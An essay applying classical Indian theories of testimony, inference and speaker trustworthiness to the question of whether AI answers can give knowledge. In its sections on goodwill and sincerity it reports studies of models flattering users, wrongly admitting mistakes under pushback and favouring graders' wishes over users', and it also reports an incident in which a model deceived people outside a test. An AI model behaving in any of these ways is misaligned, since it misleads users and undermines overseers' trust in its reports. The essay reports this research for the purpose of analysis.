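# Classical Indian theories of testimony and inference applied to trusting AI outputs

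## What did classical Indian philosophers mean by a source of knowledge?

Classical Indian epistemology is the body of argument about knowledge that Hindu, Buddhist, Jain and materialist philosophers developed in Sanskrit over nearly two thousand years. They argued across schools in a shared technical vocabulary. People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, and one of the schools' longest disputes was about when a statement gives knowledge and how much the hearer has to do first. Anyone who gets a confident answer from an AI system now faces the same question. Few scholars have brought the two subjects together, and applying the classical theories to AI is a modern extension that has to be justified by its own reasoning.

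When classical Indian philosophers ask whether someone is justified in thinking something, they usually answer by saying where the thought came from, such as seeing it, working it out or being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes the mainstream of the tradition as a set of theories about pedigree, meaning how a thought originated. The two central terms in those theories are "cognition" and "source of knowledge".

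### Cognition

A cognition (jnana) is a single episode of awareness. Picascia (2023), in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, counts dreams, hallucinations, memories and states of doubt as cognitions, along with beliefs. A cognition has an object and can be true or false of it. Translators have often rendered jnana as "knowledge", which is misleading because knowledge cannot be false.

Cognitions are also briefer than beliefs. Keating's *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing* gives the example of someone who sees a blue pot. The seeing is a momentary event that leaves behind a disposition, which is roughly what a modern philosopher would call the belief that the pot is blue. The belief gets its epistemic standing from the event that produced it, so in cases of testimony an Indian epistemologist looks first at the moment when the hearer takes in a statement.

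To count as knowledge (prama), a cognition must be true and must have come about in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* elaborates on several cases from the twelfth-century philosopher Shriharsha that meet the first condition but not the second. In one, a bookmaker closes his fist on five shells and asks a gambler how many he is holding. The gambler guesses five and is right, but he does not know it. In another, a person mistakes mist on a distant hill for smoke and infers that there is a fire. There happens to be a fire, but the person does not know it.

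### Why a source of knowledge cannot produce a falsehood

A source of knowledge (pramana) is a process, such as perception, inference or testimony, that is factive, meaning that by definition it produces only true cognitions. Vachaspati Mishra, a commentator of around 900, wrote that "a knowledge source does not deviate from its object", in the translation Picascia gives.

In ordinary English, someone can say that her eyes deceived her or that a witness gave false testimony. In the Indian usage, she did not perceive and the witness did not testify. As Picascia puts it, there can be no false testimony, though there are false statements. Someone who takes a rope for a snake has a pseudo-perception. A sign that seems to prove a conclusion but does not is a pseudo-reason (hetvabhasa). A statement that looks like testimony but does not give knowledge is pseudo-testimony (shabda-abhasa).

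In one respect this is a trick of definition, because it leaves people as fallible as before and only changes where they go wrong. Testimony by definition cannot mislead a hearer, but she can easily be wrong about whether a statement is testimony. Gangesha, the fourteenth-century author who gave the Nyaya school its later form, described pseudo-sources as close imitations of real sources that fool people for a time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020). Keating speaks of "putative testimony" when a hearer has taken in a statement but does not yet know whether it was genuine testimony. The definition gives her no way to tell. The schools discussed tests separately, as a matter of confirmation, and disagreed about when anyone needs one.

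Factivity also separates a source of knowledge from a reliable method as people now measure reliability. Suppose an AI system answers 95 of every 100 questions in some field correctly. That percentage describes the system over many occasions, while the classical question is about one cognition on one occasion. On the five occasions when the system was wrong, no source of knowledge was at work. The 95 correct answers would not automatically qualify either, since some might be right only in the way the gambler was. Neither point comes from a classical text, but both follow fairly directly from the definition.

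Shriharsha thought the whole approach failed at this point. Under one definition he attacked, knowledge is a true awareness, other than a memory, that comes from a method which never produces false ones. His Nyaya opponents also held that good qualities in the causes of an awareness fully explain its truth. If so, the causes of any true awareness, taken together, were enough to make it true and could not have produced a false one. The gambler's correct guess then counts as knowledge, although the definition was meant to exclude it.

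This difficulty also applies to machines. If we describe a method narrowly enough, including every circumstance, each true answer comes from a perfect method, but if we describe it broadly, as "guessing" or "asking a chatbot", no method is perfect. Nyaya authors needed a level of description in between, and they looked for it in particular merits and flaws of the source, which for testimony are above all those of the speaker.

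### Which schools accepted which sources

The schools agreed that perception is a source of knowledge and on little else.

| School | Main concern | Sources of knowledge it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Carvaka | Materialism, criticism of religion | Perception |
| Buddhist epistemologists, from Dignaga on | Knowledge, logic, defence of Buddhist doctrine | Perception, inference |
| Vaisheshika | What kinds of things exist | Perception, inference |
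| Nyaya | Knowledge, reasoning, debate | Perception, inference, analogy, testimony |
| Bhatta Mimamsa | Interpreting the Veda | Perception, inference, analogy, testimony, postulation, non-perception |

Inference moves from a sign to something out of view, as from smoke to fire. For Nyaya, analogy is a way of learning what a word means. A man who has heard that a gavaya, a kind of wild ox, looks like a cow later sees such an animal in the forest and recognises it as a gavaya. Postulation is how a person concludes that Devadatta, who is fat but never eats during the day, must eat at night. Non-perception is how someone knows that her glasses are not on the table. Nyaya philosophers accepted that people know things of the last two kinds, but explained this knowledge through their own four sources.

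The Carvakas rejected inference because it rests on generalisations that go beyond anything a person has perceived. They rejected testimony for a similar reason, since relying on it presupposes that the speaker tells the truth. The standard reply was that nobody could get through a day without inference or testimony, and that even the Carvaka relies on words keeping their meanings when he objects.

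Buddhists and Vaisheshikas accepted that people learn from what they hear, but they classed this learning as inference, with the speaker's trustworthiness among the premises. The Buddhist position was also newer than the table suggests. Picascia notes that thinkers in Dignaga's own tradition generally accepted testimony as a third source until the end of the fifth century. Mimamsa was also divided. Its other main branch, the followers of Prabhakara, accepted only the Veda as an independent verbal source and explained ordinary conversation by inference, according to the Sanskrit scholar Freschi (2017) in *There is only “Philosophy”*.

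Philosophers also argued over minor candidates for sources of knowledge, such as rumour. Vatsyayana, the first Nyaya commentator whose work survives, defined rumour as a chain of testimony whose originator is unknown. He did not count it as a separate source, and his school was willing to presume even rumour true until there was reason to doubt it.

### The main authors and their dates

Much of this literature consists of commentaries, and commentaries on commentaries, so the order in which the authors wrote matters more than the exact years. The Nyaya dates below mostly follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya*. Dasti and Phillips's *Akṣapāda Gautama* puts Vatsyayana at about 425 and Uddyotakara at about 550, which is why those two have ranges.

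| Text or author | Approximate date (CE) | School and role |
|---|---|---|
| *Nyaya-sutra* | 100–200 | Founding text of Nyaya, traditionally by Gautama |
| Vatsyayana | 400–450 | Nyaya; oldest surviving commentary on the *Nyaya-sutra* |
| Dignaga | 480–540 | Buddhist; brought testimony under inference |
| Uddyotakara | 550–600 | Nyaya; defended Vatsyayana against Buddhist criticism |
| Dharmakirti | Between 550 and 650 | Buddhist; reworked Dignaga's system |
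| Kumarila | 660 | Mimamsa; founder of the Bhatta branch |
| Prabhakara | 700 | Mimamsa; founder of the rival branch, perhaps Kumarila's pupil |
| Jayanta | 875 | Nyaya; author of a long independent treatise |
| Udayana | 975 | Nyaya; merged it with Vaisheshika |
| Shriharsha | 12th century | Critic of Nyaya definitions, often classed as an Advaita Vedantin |
| Gangesha | 1300–1350 | Nyaya; his *Jewel* displaced most earlier works of the school |

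Dharmakirti's dates are the least settled. The traditional estimate is 600 to 660, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011, revised April 2026) still advises caution and reports that some scholars now lean towards an earlier period. EAST's *Dharmakīrti (550-650)* points out that dating Dharmakirti earlier would also move Dignaga's dates back, because at least a generation separates the two.

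### What was at stake

The argument about words was largely about the Veda, the corpus of sacred texts whose oldest parts date from about 1200 BCE. The Mimamsa school existed to interpret the Veda, and its subject was dharma, which in practice meant the ritual acts that the Veda commands. A typical command is that whoever desires heaven should perform the agnihotra sacrifice, and no one can check this by looking. The school reasoned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*, that perception reaches only what is present and dharma is always something still to be brought about, so only language can make dharma known. Mimamsa's project would therefore have no foundation if words were not a source of knowledge in their own right.

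Mimamsakas added that nobody composed the Veda, so it is free of the lies and mistakes of human speakers. Nyaya philosophers accepted the Veda but found the idea of an authorless sentence unintelligible. They held that every statement comes from someone who means to communicate, and that the Veda comes from God. The Buddhists rejected the Veda's authority and said that their own teachings rested on reasoning and experience. Dharmakirti applied this view consistently and denied that any scripture, including Buddhist scripture, is a source of knowledge.

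These philosophers certainly had a motive to build theories of knowledge that supported what they already believed, but that does not settle whether their arguments are good. Kumarila's principle of intrinsic validity, that a cognition counts as true by itself unless something overturns it, is logically independent of his beliefs about the Veda and has to be judged separately. The theories also concerned daily life. Vatsyayana observed that people rely on what they learn from others to conduct their everyday affairs, and Uddyotakara thought that testimony covers more than any other source of knowledge.

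### Why "testimony" is an imperfect translation

The Sanskrit word translated here as "testimony" is shabda, which means "word" or "sound". The *Nyaya-sutra* defines shabda, as a source of knowledge, as the statement of a trustworthy speaker (apta), someone who knows the matter and wants to report it accurately. "Testimony" fits this definition well, but Freschi argues that it doesn't fit the Mimamsa view, because the English word comes from the Latin for "witness" and Mimamsa holds that the Veda has no witness behind it. She uses "linguistic communication as an instrument of knowledge" instead, which is clumsier but leaves open whether a speaker matters.

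A contributor to the Indian Philosophy Blog raises a different worry, that "testimony" suggests one person deliberately instructing another, when most learning from words happens in passing. The same post gives a case with no human witness. Someone uses Google Maps to look up the distance between two places, a distance no one has ever asked or thought about. The program generates accurate words, and the reader learns something nobody previously believed. Whether that counts as shabda is open to dispute, but "testimony" is plainly a strained name for it. The contributor keeps the English word anyway, with caveats, because it makes comparison with modern philosophy easier.

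Classical authors had spoken language in mind, so their accounts also fit text on a screen imperfectly. Freschi reports that they tended to treat writing as a case of inference, in which the reader infers the sounds from the marks. She connects this with the habit of reading aloud and suggests that a philosopher today might reasonably see writing differently.

### How an AI answer comes about

An AI answer is a statement that a large language model produces, with or without search and other tools. The model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the text's actual continuation more probable. In a second stage, people or automatic graders, such as other models and programs that check mathematical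 results, score the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The model answers a user's question piece by piece, with each piece depending on the question and on what it has generated so far. Many current systems generate intermediate steps before the answer. Many can also search the web, open documents or run code, and the results become part of the text from which the model continues. An answer may therefore rest on patterns from training, on a page just retrieved, or on both, and readers cannot always tell which from the wording.

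A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Some researchers use the term more widely, for anything in a summary that the original document does not support, even if it is true. Hallucinations happen partly because models are trained to predict likely text, and a likely-sounding reference need not exist. Training also rewards guessing when graders give no credit for "I don't know". Search reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a model can still misreport the page it has found.

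The classical term "pseudo-testimony" covers much more than hallucination. It also includes lies and honest mistakes, and for Gangesha even a true cognition is not knowledge if it did not come about properly. An AI system that accurately repeats an error from a web page has not hallucinated, but its answer is still pseudo-testimony by the Indian definition.

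## What makes a speaker trustworthy, and does an AI system qualify?

The *Nyaya-sutra* (1.1.7) defines testimony as the statement of a trustworthy speaker (*aptopadeshah shabdah*), but it does not explain what makes a speaker trustworthy. Vatsyayana answered that question in his commentary, and later members of the school changed his answer in a way that matters for machines. He seems to require that a speaker has seen what she describes, while his successors also accept a speaker who worked it out or learned it from someone else.

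### Vatsyayana's conditions

Vatsyayana's commentary, as translated in *Nyaya philosophy* (Gangopadhyaya, 1967), describes a trustworthy person as someone who has direct knowledge of an object and speaks from a desire to communicate it as he knows it. Later, when defending the authority of the Veda, Vatsyayana adds compassion towards living beings. *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck* (Das, 2021) combines the two passages into three requirements: direct acquaintance with the matter, goodwill towards the hearers, and a wish to report things as the speaker found them.

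Vachaspati explained why goodwill belongs in a theory of knowledge. Someone who knows the truth may keep it to himself out of laziness or indifference to the hearer, or may say the opposite out of malice. Munsi (2017), in *Śrīharṣa Miśra’s critique of Trustworthiness*, follows the scholar Prabal Kumar Sen in setting out Vachaspati's account as four conditions, each with the faults that would violate it.

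| What the speaker needs | Faults that break the condition |
|---|---|
| First-hand knowledge of the matter | Ignorance, mistaken belief |
| A desire to pass it on undistorted | Lack of compassion, selfishness, a wish to mislead |
| An effort to speak that follows from the desire | Laziness |
| The ability to speak properly | Carelessness, defects of the speech organs |

The requirement that a speaker be motivated to speak at all is unusual. Freschi has found it in only one author outside India, the twentieth-century philosopher Józef Bocheński.

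The conditions apply regardless of birth or religion. Vatsyayana says that the definition applies equally to a seer, a noble and a *mleccha* (a foreigner or "barbarian" who lives outside Vedic custom). A foreigner who knows the road and wants to help can therefore give a traveller knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology treats the remark as egalitarian, since priests had a privileged position in interpreting the Veda.

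This equality has a limit. The next aphorism separates testimony about things people can reach in this world from testimony about things they can reach only in the afterlife, such as heaven. Vatsyayana connects this division with the difference between ordinary people and seers.

### Does the speaker have to have seen it?

Read literally, the first condition excludes many people who clearly know their subject. Das gives the example of a palaeontologist who has made many good inferences about dinosaurs from fossils but has never seen a living one. On Vatsyayana's wording, she is not a trustworthy speaker about dinosaurs. Uddyotakara, the next commentator, largely kept that wording.

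Vachaspati reinterpreted being "directly acquainted" with something to mean having established it by a firm source of knowledge, whichever source that is, so the palaeontologist qualifies. According to Picascia, Jayanta, writing at about the same time, said more openly that the term "trustworthy" should not be limited to people with direct knowledge.

Scholars disagree about whether the Nyaya formula allows a speaker who knows something only because someone else told her. Freschi says that it rules out such chains of testimony, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia's article says that chains are acceptable as long as the first speaker knew the matter in some other way. The two statements probably fit different stages of the school. Vatsyayana's wording seems to exclude chains, but Vachaspati later accepts any firm source of knowledge. Since Nyaya counts testimony as such a source, a person can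 then pass on what she learned from a trustworthy speaker. She cannot pass on what she learned from a liar or a fool, because their testimony is not a source of knowledge.

Freschi also suggests that one reason for the older restriction was that a chain of speakers depends on memory. The school did not accept memory as a source of knowledge, since it often goes wrong when it does more than store things.

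### Shriharsha's attack

Shriharsha thought no account of trustworthiness could succeed. In *The Sweets of Refutation*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, he held Nyaya philosophers to their own standards for definitions. They required a good definition to cover every instance of the thing and nothing else, avoid circularity, and name a single property that all the instances share. Munsi follows the argument through a series of attempted definitions.

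Defining a trustworthy speaker as someone who describes things as he has seen them would include a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver and says "This is silver." The Nyaya philosopher adds that the speaker must have seen the thing through a source of knowledge. That still includes a man who knows he is holding a shell but calls it silver, by a slip of the tongue or in order to cheat. So the philosopher also requires the speaker to describe things exactly as he came to know them. Shriharsha objects that a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. Munsi's example is a man who knows that a lake is full of water and says that it is full of water and fire.

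If a trustworthy speaker had to report everything he knows about the matter, and nothing more, nobody would qualify. A person who says there is a jar on the ground leaves out the cloth and the building that are also there.

The philosopher then drops the demand for completeness and asks only that a trustworthy speaker never say anything he does not know. Shriharsha replies with the example of Yudhishthira, the hero of the *Mahabharata* whom tradition regards as the model of truthfulness. During the war, Yudhishthira announced the death of "Ashvatthaman, the man or the elephant", although he knew it was the elephant of that name. If one such statement disqualifies a speaker, Yudhishthira does not qualify as trustworthy, and ordinary people cannot hope to.

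One could still fall back on calling a person trustworthy in the matter at hand, whatever he has said about other things. Shriharsha answers that this is too particular, because it picks out this speaker on this subject and gives no general rule.

He also rejects a definition based on the absence of faults. In his example, a man with the usual human faults means to say "There is no jar" but accidentally says "There is a jar", and there is one. His hearer gains a true cognition and can fetch the jar, even though the speaker was faulty. No one is entirely without faults either, as Yudhishthira again shows. Requiring only freedom from one particular fault, such as the wish to deceive, would still allow carelessness and error.

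Munsi concludes that trustworthiness cannot be a criterion for deciding whether a cognition is valid, and that even if it could, there might be nobody who meets it.

### What Nyaya can reply

Several of these objections apply only to a carelessly worded definition. Vatsyayana required a speaker to have knowledge and a sincere wish to report it, which already excludes both the man who is wrong about the silver and the man who lies about it. Vachaspati's requirement of care excludes slips of the tongue.

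Yudhishthira is harder to dismiss, because he shows that trustworthiness cannot be a permanent trait that a person either has or lacks. The best reply is that a person can be trustworthy about one object and not about another, which Shriharsha called too particular. Vatsyayana's own definition refers to knowledge of "an object", and trustworthiness remains the same relation whatever the object, much as "owner" has one meaning although people own different houses. Munsi's example of a thief who honestly and willingly testifies to another thief's theft supports this reading. Munsi takes the case to show that the Nyaya criteria are arbitrary, but it seems more natural to say that the thief is a bad man who is a trustworthy witness to that theft.

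The complaint that trustworthiness is useless as a criterion is stronger. Munsi points out that only someone with first-hand knowledge can verify that another person has it, and that even this test can mislead. Suppose A knows 300 words of German and B knows 3,000. B asks A about a few words, all of which happen to be among A's 300, and concludes that A knows German well. Uddyotakara and Jayanta would reply that a hearer can gain knowledge from a trustworthy speaker without first establishing that the speaker is trustworthy. If so, B is mistaken about whom to trust in future, but could still have learned from A the few words he explained correctly.

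Gangesha may have gone much further. Das argues that he gave up the idea that a speaker's knowledge matters to whether a hearer gains knowledge. On this reading, Gangesha answered the problem of lucky truths, which Shriharsha had raised against the school, by counting some lucky truths as knowledge. The man who blurted out the truth about the jar would then give his hearer knowledge after all. This reply largely concedes Shriharsha's objection, since a speaker's trustworthiness would no longer matter much.

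Other scholars disagree with Das about how Gangesha would judge such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gangesha describes him as still tying testimony to a trustworthy expert, meaning someone who knows the truth and wants to communicate it faithfully. If Das is right, whether an AI system is a trustworthy speaker would matter far less to a late Nyaya philosopher than to an early one.

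### Can an AI system be acquainted with what it reports?

None of these philosophers considered a talking machine, so their texts do not settle whether one could meet their conditions. Vatsyayana's remark about foreigners counters the objection that an AI system is the wrong sort of outsider, but not the objection that it may have no mind, since seers, nobles and foreigners all have minds. Whether a language model represents what it says in a way that counts as knowledge is a further question. Users can still apply the conditions in their outward form by examining where an answer comes from and what influences it.

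Read literally, Vatsyayana's first condition excludes a language model for most of the questions people ask. The model has never visited Paris or had measles, for example. An exception is when a user uploads a contract and asks how long the notice period is. The contract's text is then part of the system's input, so the system has access to the thing it describes. The same is true of a photograph, or of the output of a program the system has just run. The system can still misreport any of these, as an eyewitness can.

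Vachaspati's change makes it easier for an AI system to qualify. Much of the text that developers use for training came from people who knew what they were writing about, and a model's answer could pass on what they knew. But Vachaspati still requires the speaker to have *established* the matter. A student who learns from a good textbook that Canberra is the capital of Australia has received a true statement from someone who knew it. Training a model on the same textbook slightly adjusts its parameters, as training on a novel or a crank's website would, and nothing at that point establishes that the sentence about Canberra is true. In the second stage of training, graders reward accurate answers to the questions they see, but they do not check everything the model might later state.

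So the link between the people who knew and the answer a user reads is statistical. For Canberra this hardly matters, since thousands of informed writers have stated the fact and very few have contradicted them, and the answer can fairly be said to go back to people who knew. For the birth date of a minor official, on which two web pages disagree, the link is too weak to meet Vachaspati's requirement of a "firm" source. The same model can therefore meet the first condition on one question and fail it on the next, though both answers may sound equally sure.

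The old worry about memory also applies to AI systems, because an answer from training resembles a recollection, which a mind rebuilds each time and can get wrong. A page that the system has just retrieved is closer to a written record, so search brings an AI answer nearer to an acceptable chain of testimony, provided that whoever wrote the page knew the subject.

Some answers do not depend on other people's knowledge in this way. If a system produces a new proof of a theorem and a separate program checks every step, the result comes from something more like inference than testimony, and the closest comparison is Das's palaeontologist. This is perhaps the strongest case for saying that an AI system meets Vachaspati's version of the first condition.

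Competence in one area does not carry over to another. Freschi notes that a human expert who is a world authority on one science is not an authority on science in general. Munsi's German test suggests how users might overlook this with AI. A doctor trying out a chatbot will probably ask about common conditions she knows well, which are also the ones textbooks and websites cover most thoroughly. If it passes, she has learned something about its answers on common conditions. But the rare disease she looks up a month later may lie outside the area where it is reliable, which corresponds to the 300 words in Munsi's test.

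### Goodwill

Nobody knows whether an AI system could have compassion, but there is evidence on whether its answers help the person who asked or only please them.

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic answers made participants less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced they were right. Participants also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

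That last finding makes it harder to judge a speaker's goodwill by how the conversation feels. Vachaspati describes a trustworthy person as knowing things that help people gain benefits and avoid harms. A model that encourages someone to prolong a quarrel does not meet that description, however kind it sounds. These results concern personal advice, where many people seek approval, and do not show that the same models would flatter a user on factual questions, such as the boiling point of water.

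### Sincerity

The third condition is a wish to report things as one found them. Sycophancy matters here too, because a model may change a factual answer to suit the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants. In one experiment, after the assistant answered a question, the user said that the answer did not seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure. One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers also examined human judgments that developers used in training and found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views.

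Those models are long obsolete, and the figure is no guide to current ones. The design is still a good test of Vatsyayana's condition. The facts were the same before and after the user objected, so any change in the answer came from something else.

Besides seeking the approval of users, a model might learn to seek the approval of the graders who score it in training. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of the model from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes its behaviour favoured. The later versions' behaviour favoured the grader's wishes more than that of the earlier versions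 did.

Because the run left out safety training, its result does not apply directly to the models the public uses. It does show that this kind of training can push a model towards pleasing whoever scores its answers. How much that would damage sincerity depends on the subject. A model has to be right to score well if a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. But when graders rely on impressions, an answer that only seems right will score just as well, and users cannot easily tell it from a correct one.

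A more serious failure of honesty occurred in July 2026, when an Anthropic model used deception against people outside a test that the UK AI Security Institute was running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test ran with some of the usual safeguards off, and one episode cannot show how common such behaviour is. The incident would permanently disqualify the model under the strict standard that Shriharsha applied to Yudhishthira. Trustworthiness in a particular matter is a more sensible standard, and under it the incident does not make the model's answers about grammar any less trustworthy. But the incident does remove any ground for assuming that an AI system could not mislead people.

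A defender of AI could object that this focuses too much on motives. Freschi discusses a man who believes that the Eiffel Tower is to his left, looks at his map, and tells a tourist, correctly, that it is to the right. The tourist can rely on him even though he does not believe what he says. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a biology teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately, and concludes that epistemologists should attend to what speakers say rather than what they believe. If she is right, whether a model believes its answers or wants anything matters less than whether its answers follow the facts and stay the same when the user's wishes change. Replacing Vatsyayana's condition with this test of behaviour is a real departure from early Nyaya, but people can carry out the test.

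Vachaspati's minor faults are easier to apply to AI systems. A system that summarises a long file after reading only the first part shows something very like carelessness. One that omits an important warning to keep its answer short shows the kind of fault he called laziness, whatever the internal cause.

No current AI system is a trustworthy speaker in Vatsyayana's sense when judged on all its answers. A system comes closest when a user gives it a document and asks a factual question without hinting at the answer they want. Even then, it meets the conditions about motive only if we accept steady behaviour in place of a desire to tell the truth.

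### Could someone else be the speaker?

When words had no obvious speaker, Nyaya philosophers looked for one further back, which is how they concluded that God was the author of the Veda. A person who doubts that an AI system can be a trustworthy speaker might likewise ask who is behind the answer.

An AI developer cannot be a witness to something that none of its staff has established, even though it is the obvious candidate for the speaker behind a chatbot's answers. Freschi borrows a case from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady in which an unknown call-centre employee tells a customer how much she owes on her phone bill, reading from a screen and doing hardly more than an answering machine could. It seems natural to treat the phone company as the real speaker, since it has a record of the amount and wants the customer to know it. An AI developer may also want users to receive correct answers,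 but it has no such record. When someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, probably no one at the developer has considered the question.

The comparison works better when a business uses a chatbot to answer questions about itself. An airline knows its own refund rules and intends customers to learn them from its chatbot. If the chatbot's answer is correct, the airline is the speaker in much the same way as the phone company is.

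A developer's good record on answers people can check does not justify trusting the rest in the way Nyaya authors argued for trusting the Veda. Freschi reports that they held the Veda's author also composed the Ayurveda, the traditional body of medical teaching, whose claims people can test. They took its success in medicine as evidence that the author also knew about matters no one can test. This argument relies on a single author who knows both subjects, whereas a developer whose system answers well on medicine and law may know neither.

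The speakers could also be the people who wrote the training text. Many of them had the knowledge and sincerity that Vatsyayana requires. But an answer usually draws on many writers, and it may combine their words into a statement that none of them made. Such a statement resembles what Vatsyayana called rumour, except that a rumour starts with something a person said.

The lack of a single author also causes trouble when an AI answer is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Indian epistemology gives the stock example of the Sanskrit word *saindhava*, which can mean salt or a horse. When someone asks for *saindhava* at dinner, the hearer works out from the situation that he wants salt. Nyaya philosophers held that in such cases the hearer has to consider what the speaker intended. An AI answer based on thousands of texts has no single writer whose intention could settle what an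 ambiguous word means. The user can ask the system what it meant, but the reply is another AI answer that also lacks a single writer.

The most promising candidate for a trustworthy speaker is a source that the system cites. Suppose the answer about the two medicines links to a page by a hospital pharmacist. The pharmacist can know the matter, care about patients and want to state it accurately, and she satisfies Vatsyayana's conditions as well as anyone. The AI system is then a messenger, and its motives matter less than whether it has accurately conveyed what she wrote.

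Shriharsha's sentence about the lake is a useful warning here. An AI's answer can take its first half from the pharmacist and add a second half she never wrote, with one link at the end that appears to support both. The reader has to open the linked page to find out which half the pharmacist wrote. The reader can then ask about the pharmacist what Vatsyayana would have asked about any other person. If another AI system wrote the page, the reader has to look for a speaker again.

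## Must a hearer have evidence of reliability before a statement gives knowledge?

Suppose a reader follows the link in an AI answer to a page by a pharmacist who knows her subject and reports it accurately, but he has no idea whether she is reliable. Nyaya philosophers thought he could still gain knowledge from her page, because it is enough that she is trustworthy, even if he doesn't know it. The Buddhist philosophers Dignaga and Dharmakirti thought he needed evidence of his own first, though they disagreed about what would count as enough.

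### Testimony as inference

The Vaisheshikas and Dignaga both classed learning from words as inference, but two different inferences were involved. One is about what words mean. Graheli (2017), in *Bhaṭṭa Jayanta*, sets out the Vaisheshika argument as Jayanta reported it. Someone who sees smoke thinks of a fire she cannot see, because she has learned that the two go together. Someone who hears "cow" thinks of a cow that may be out of sight, because she has learned that the word goes with the animal. In both cases she perceives a sign and uses a general connection she already knew to think of something she does not perceive.

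Jayanta found several differences between understanding a sentence and inferring fire from smoke. Smoke and fire occur together, whereas the word "cow" is in the speaker's mouth and the cow is on the ground. People can say "Yudhishthira" long after Yudhishthira has died. A competent listener also understands a verse that a poet has just composed, though she cannot have learned in advance what the whole sentence goes with. These are good reasons to deny that the two work alike, but they do not explain why the listener should think the verse is true.

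The other inference concerns truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology attributes it to both Vaisheshikas and Buddhists. The hearer reasons that the speaker is trustworthy and has said *p*, and that trustworthy people who know the truth pass it on faithfully, so *p* is true. She therefore has to know from evidence other than the statement itself that the speaker is trustworthy.

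Dignaga came to this inference through a problem about heaven. A person who infers fire from smoke has seen fires before, but someone who hears a teacher describe heaven has never seen it. An objector asked whether she gains anything more than an idea of her own making. Dignaga replied, in a half-verse that later authors often quoted, that the statements of trustworthy people are alike in being reliable. He did not say what these statements resemble. Picascia follows Helmut Krasser, who takes Dignaga to mean that such people are as reliable about things a hearer cannot verify as about things she can. On this reading, the hearer tests the teacher where she can, concludes that he is credible, and then believes him about heaven.

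### Dharmakirti's objections

Dharmakirti agreed with Dignaga that a hearer needs independent evidence, but he doubted that she could get it by judging the speaker's character.

Dharmakirti argued that people tell the truth or lie because of virtues and flaws in their minds, which nobody else can perceive. A hearer would have to infer those qualities from how a speaker behaves and talks. But people can control both and have many motives for doing so, which means a liar can act just as an honest person would. Dharmakirti calls trustworthiness *durbodha*, which is stronger than "difficult to know" but not quite "impossible to know". Picascia points to supporting research in social psychology, which finds that people are poor at judging who is sincere and competent.

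A speaker's good record does not solve the problem either, because she may still be lying or misinformed this time. Dharmakirti observed that people who are right about one thing are sometimes wrong about others, and that there is no necessary connection between a person's making a statement and its being true.

Smoke is evidence of fire because fire produces it. A speaker's wish to express something produces a statement, so Dharmakirti concluded that words "only make known a speaker's intention". If a man says that there are ripe mangoes by the river, his neighbour can infer that he means to say so. To know whether the mangoes are there, she has to go and look or find some other sign of them.

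Jayanta objected that this gets the order wrong. In Graheli's account, Jayanta holds that a hearer must understand the statement about the river and the mangoes before she can infer that the speaker meant to convey it. Until then, she could infer from the sound of speech at most that some living being wanted to speak. Jayanta is probably right about the order in which these thoughts occur, but Dharmakirti can accept it because his claim is about what the words are evidence for.

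His standard requires a link with no exceptions, which no human being's record provides. A doctor who has given good advice for thirty years could still be wrong tomorrow, so by this standard her patient does not gain knowledge from her advice alone. Kumarila raised similar doubts about inferring that a speaker is trustworthy. Picascia reports that later Buddhist and Nyaya authors answered such doubts by linking reliability to omniscience. An omniscient speaker could not be mistaken, but a hearer would need to find out that he was omniscient, which looks harder than finding out that he was honest.

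### From claims people can check to claims they cannot

Dignaga's reasoning about heaven resembles the Nyaya argument that the success of the Ayurveda's medical texts is evidence for the authority of the Veda. That argument goes back to the *Nyaya-sutra* (2.1.68). Krasser thinks Dignaga took his own distinction from the Nyaya division of testimony into statements about this world and statements about the next. If so, the two schools used much the same argument for rival scriptures.

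Dharmakirti worked out a stricter version of it but denied that even this version gives knowledge. Eltschinger (2020), in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt?*, explains that Dharmakirti divided objects into three kinds: those people can perceive, such as a table; those they can infer, such as a fire on a distant hill; and "radically inaccessible" things that ordinary people can neither perceive nor infer, such as exactly which deed brings which result in a later life. He allowed people to turn to scripture only for the third kind. Where perception or reasoning can settle a question, a Buddhist should follow them even against Buddhist scripture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dharmakirti.

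Dharmakirti held that before relying on a scripture, a person should test every claim in it that perception and inference can reach, and check it for contradictions. For example, a text that teaches that wrongdoing consists of desire and the acts that come from it should not prescribe ritual bathing to remove wrongdoing, because bathing does not remove desire. He also described a shorter test, in which a person checks only the central teachings. If these are sound, she may assume the rest is too, since nothing counts against it and the speaker would have had no purpose in making false statements.

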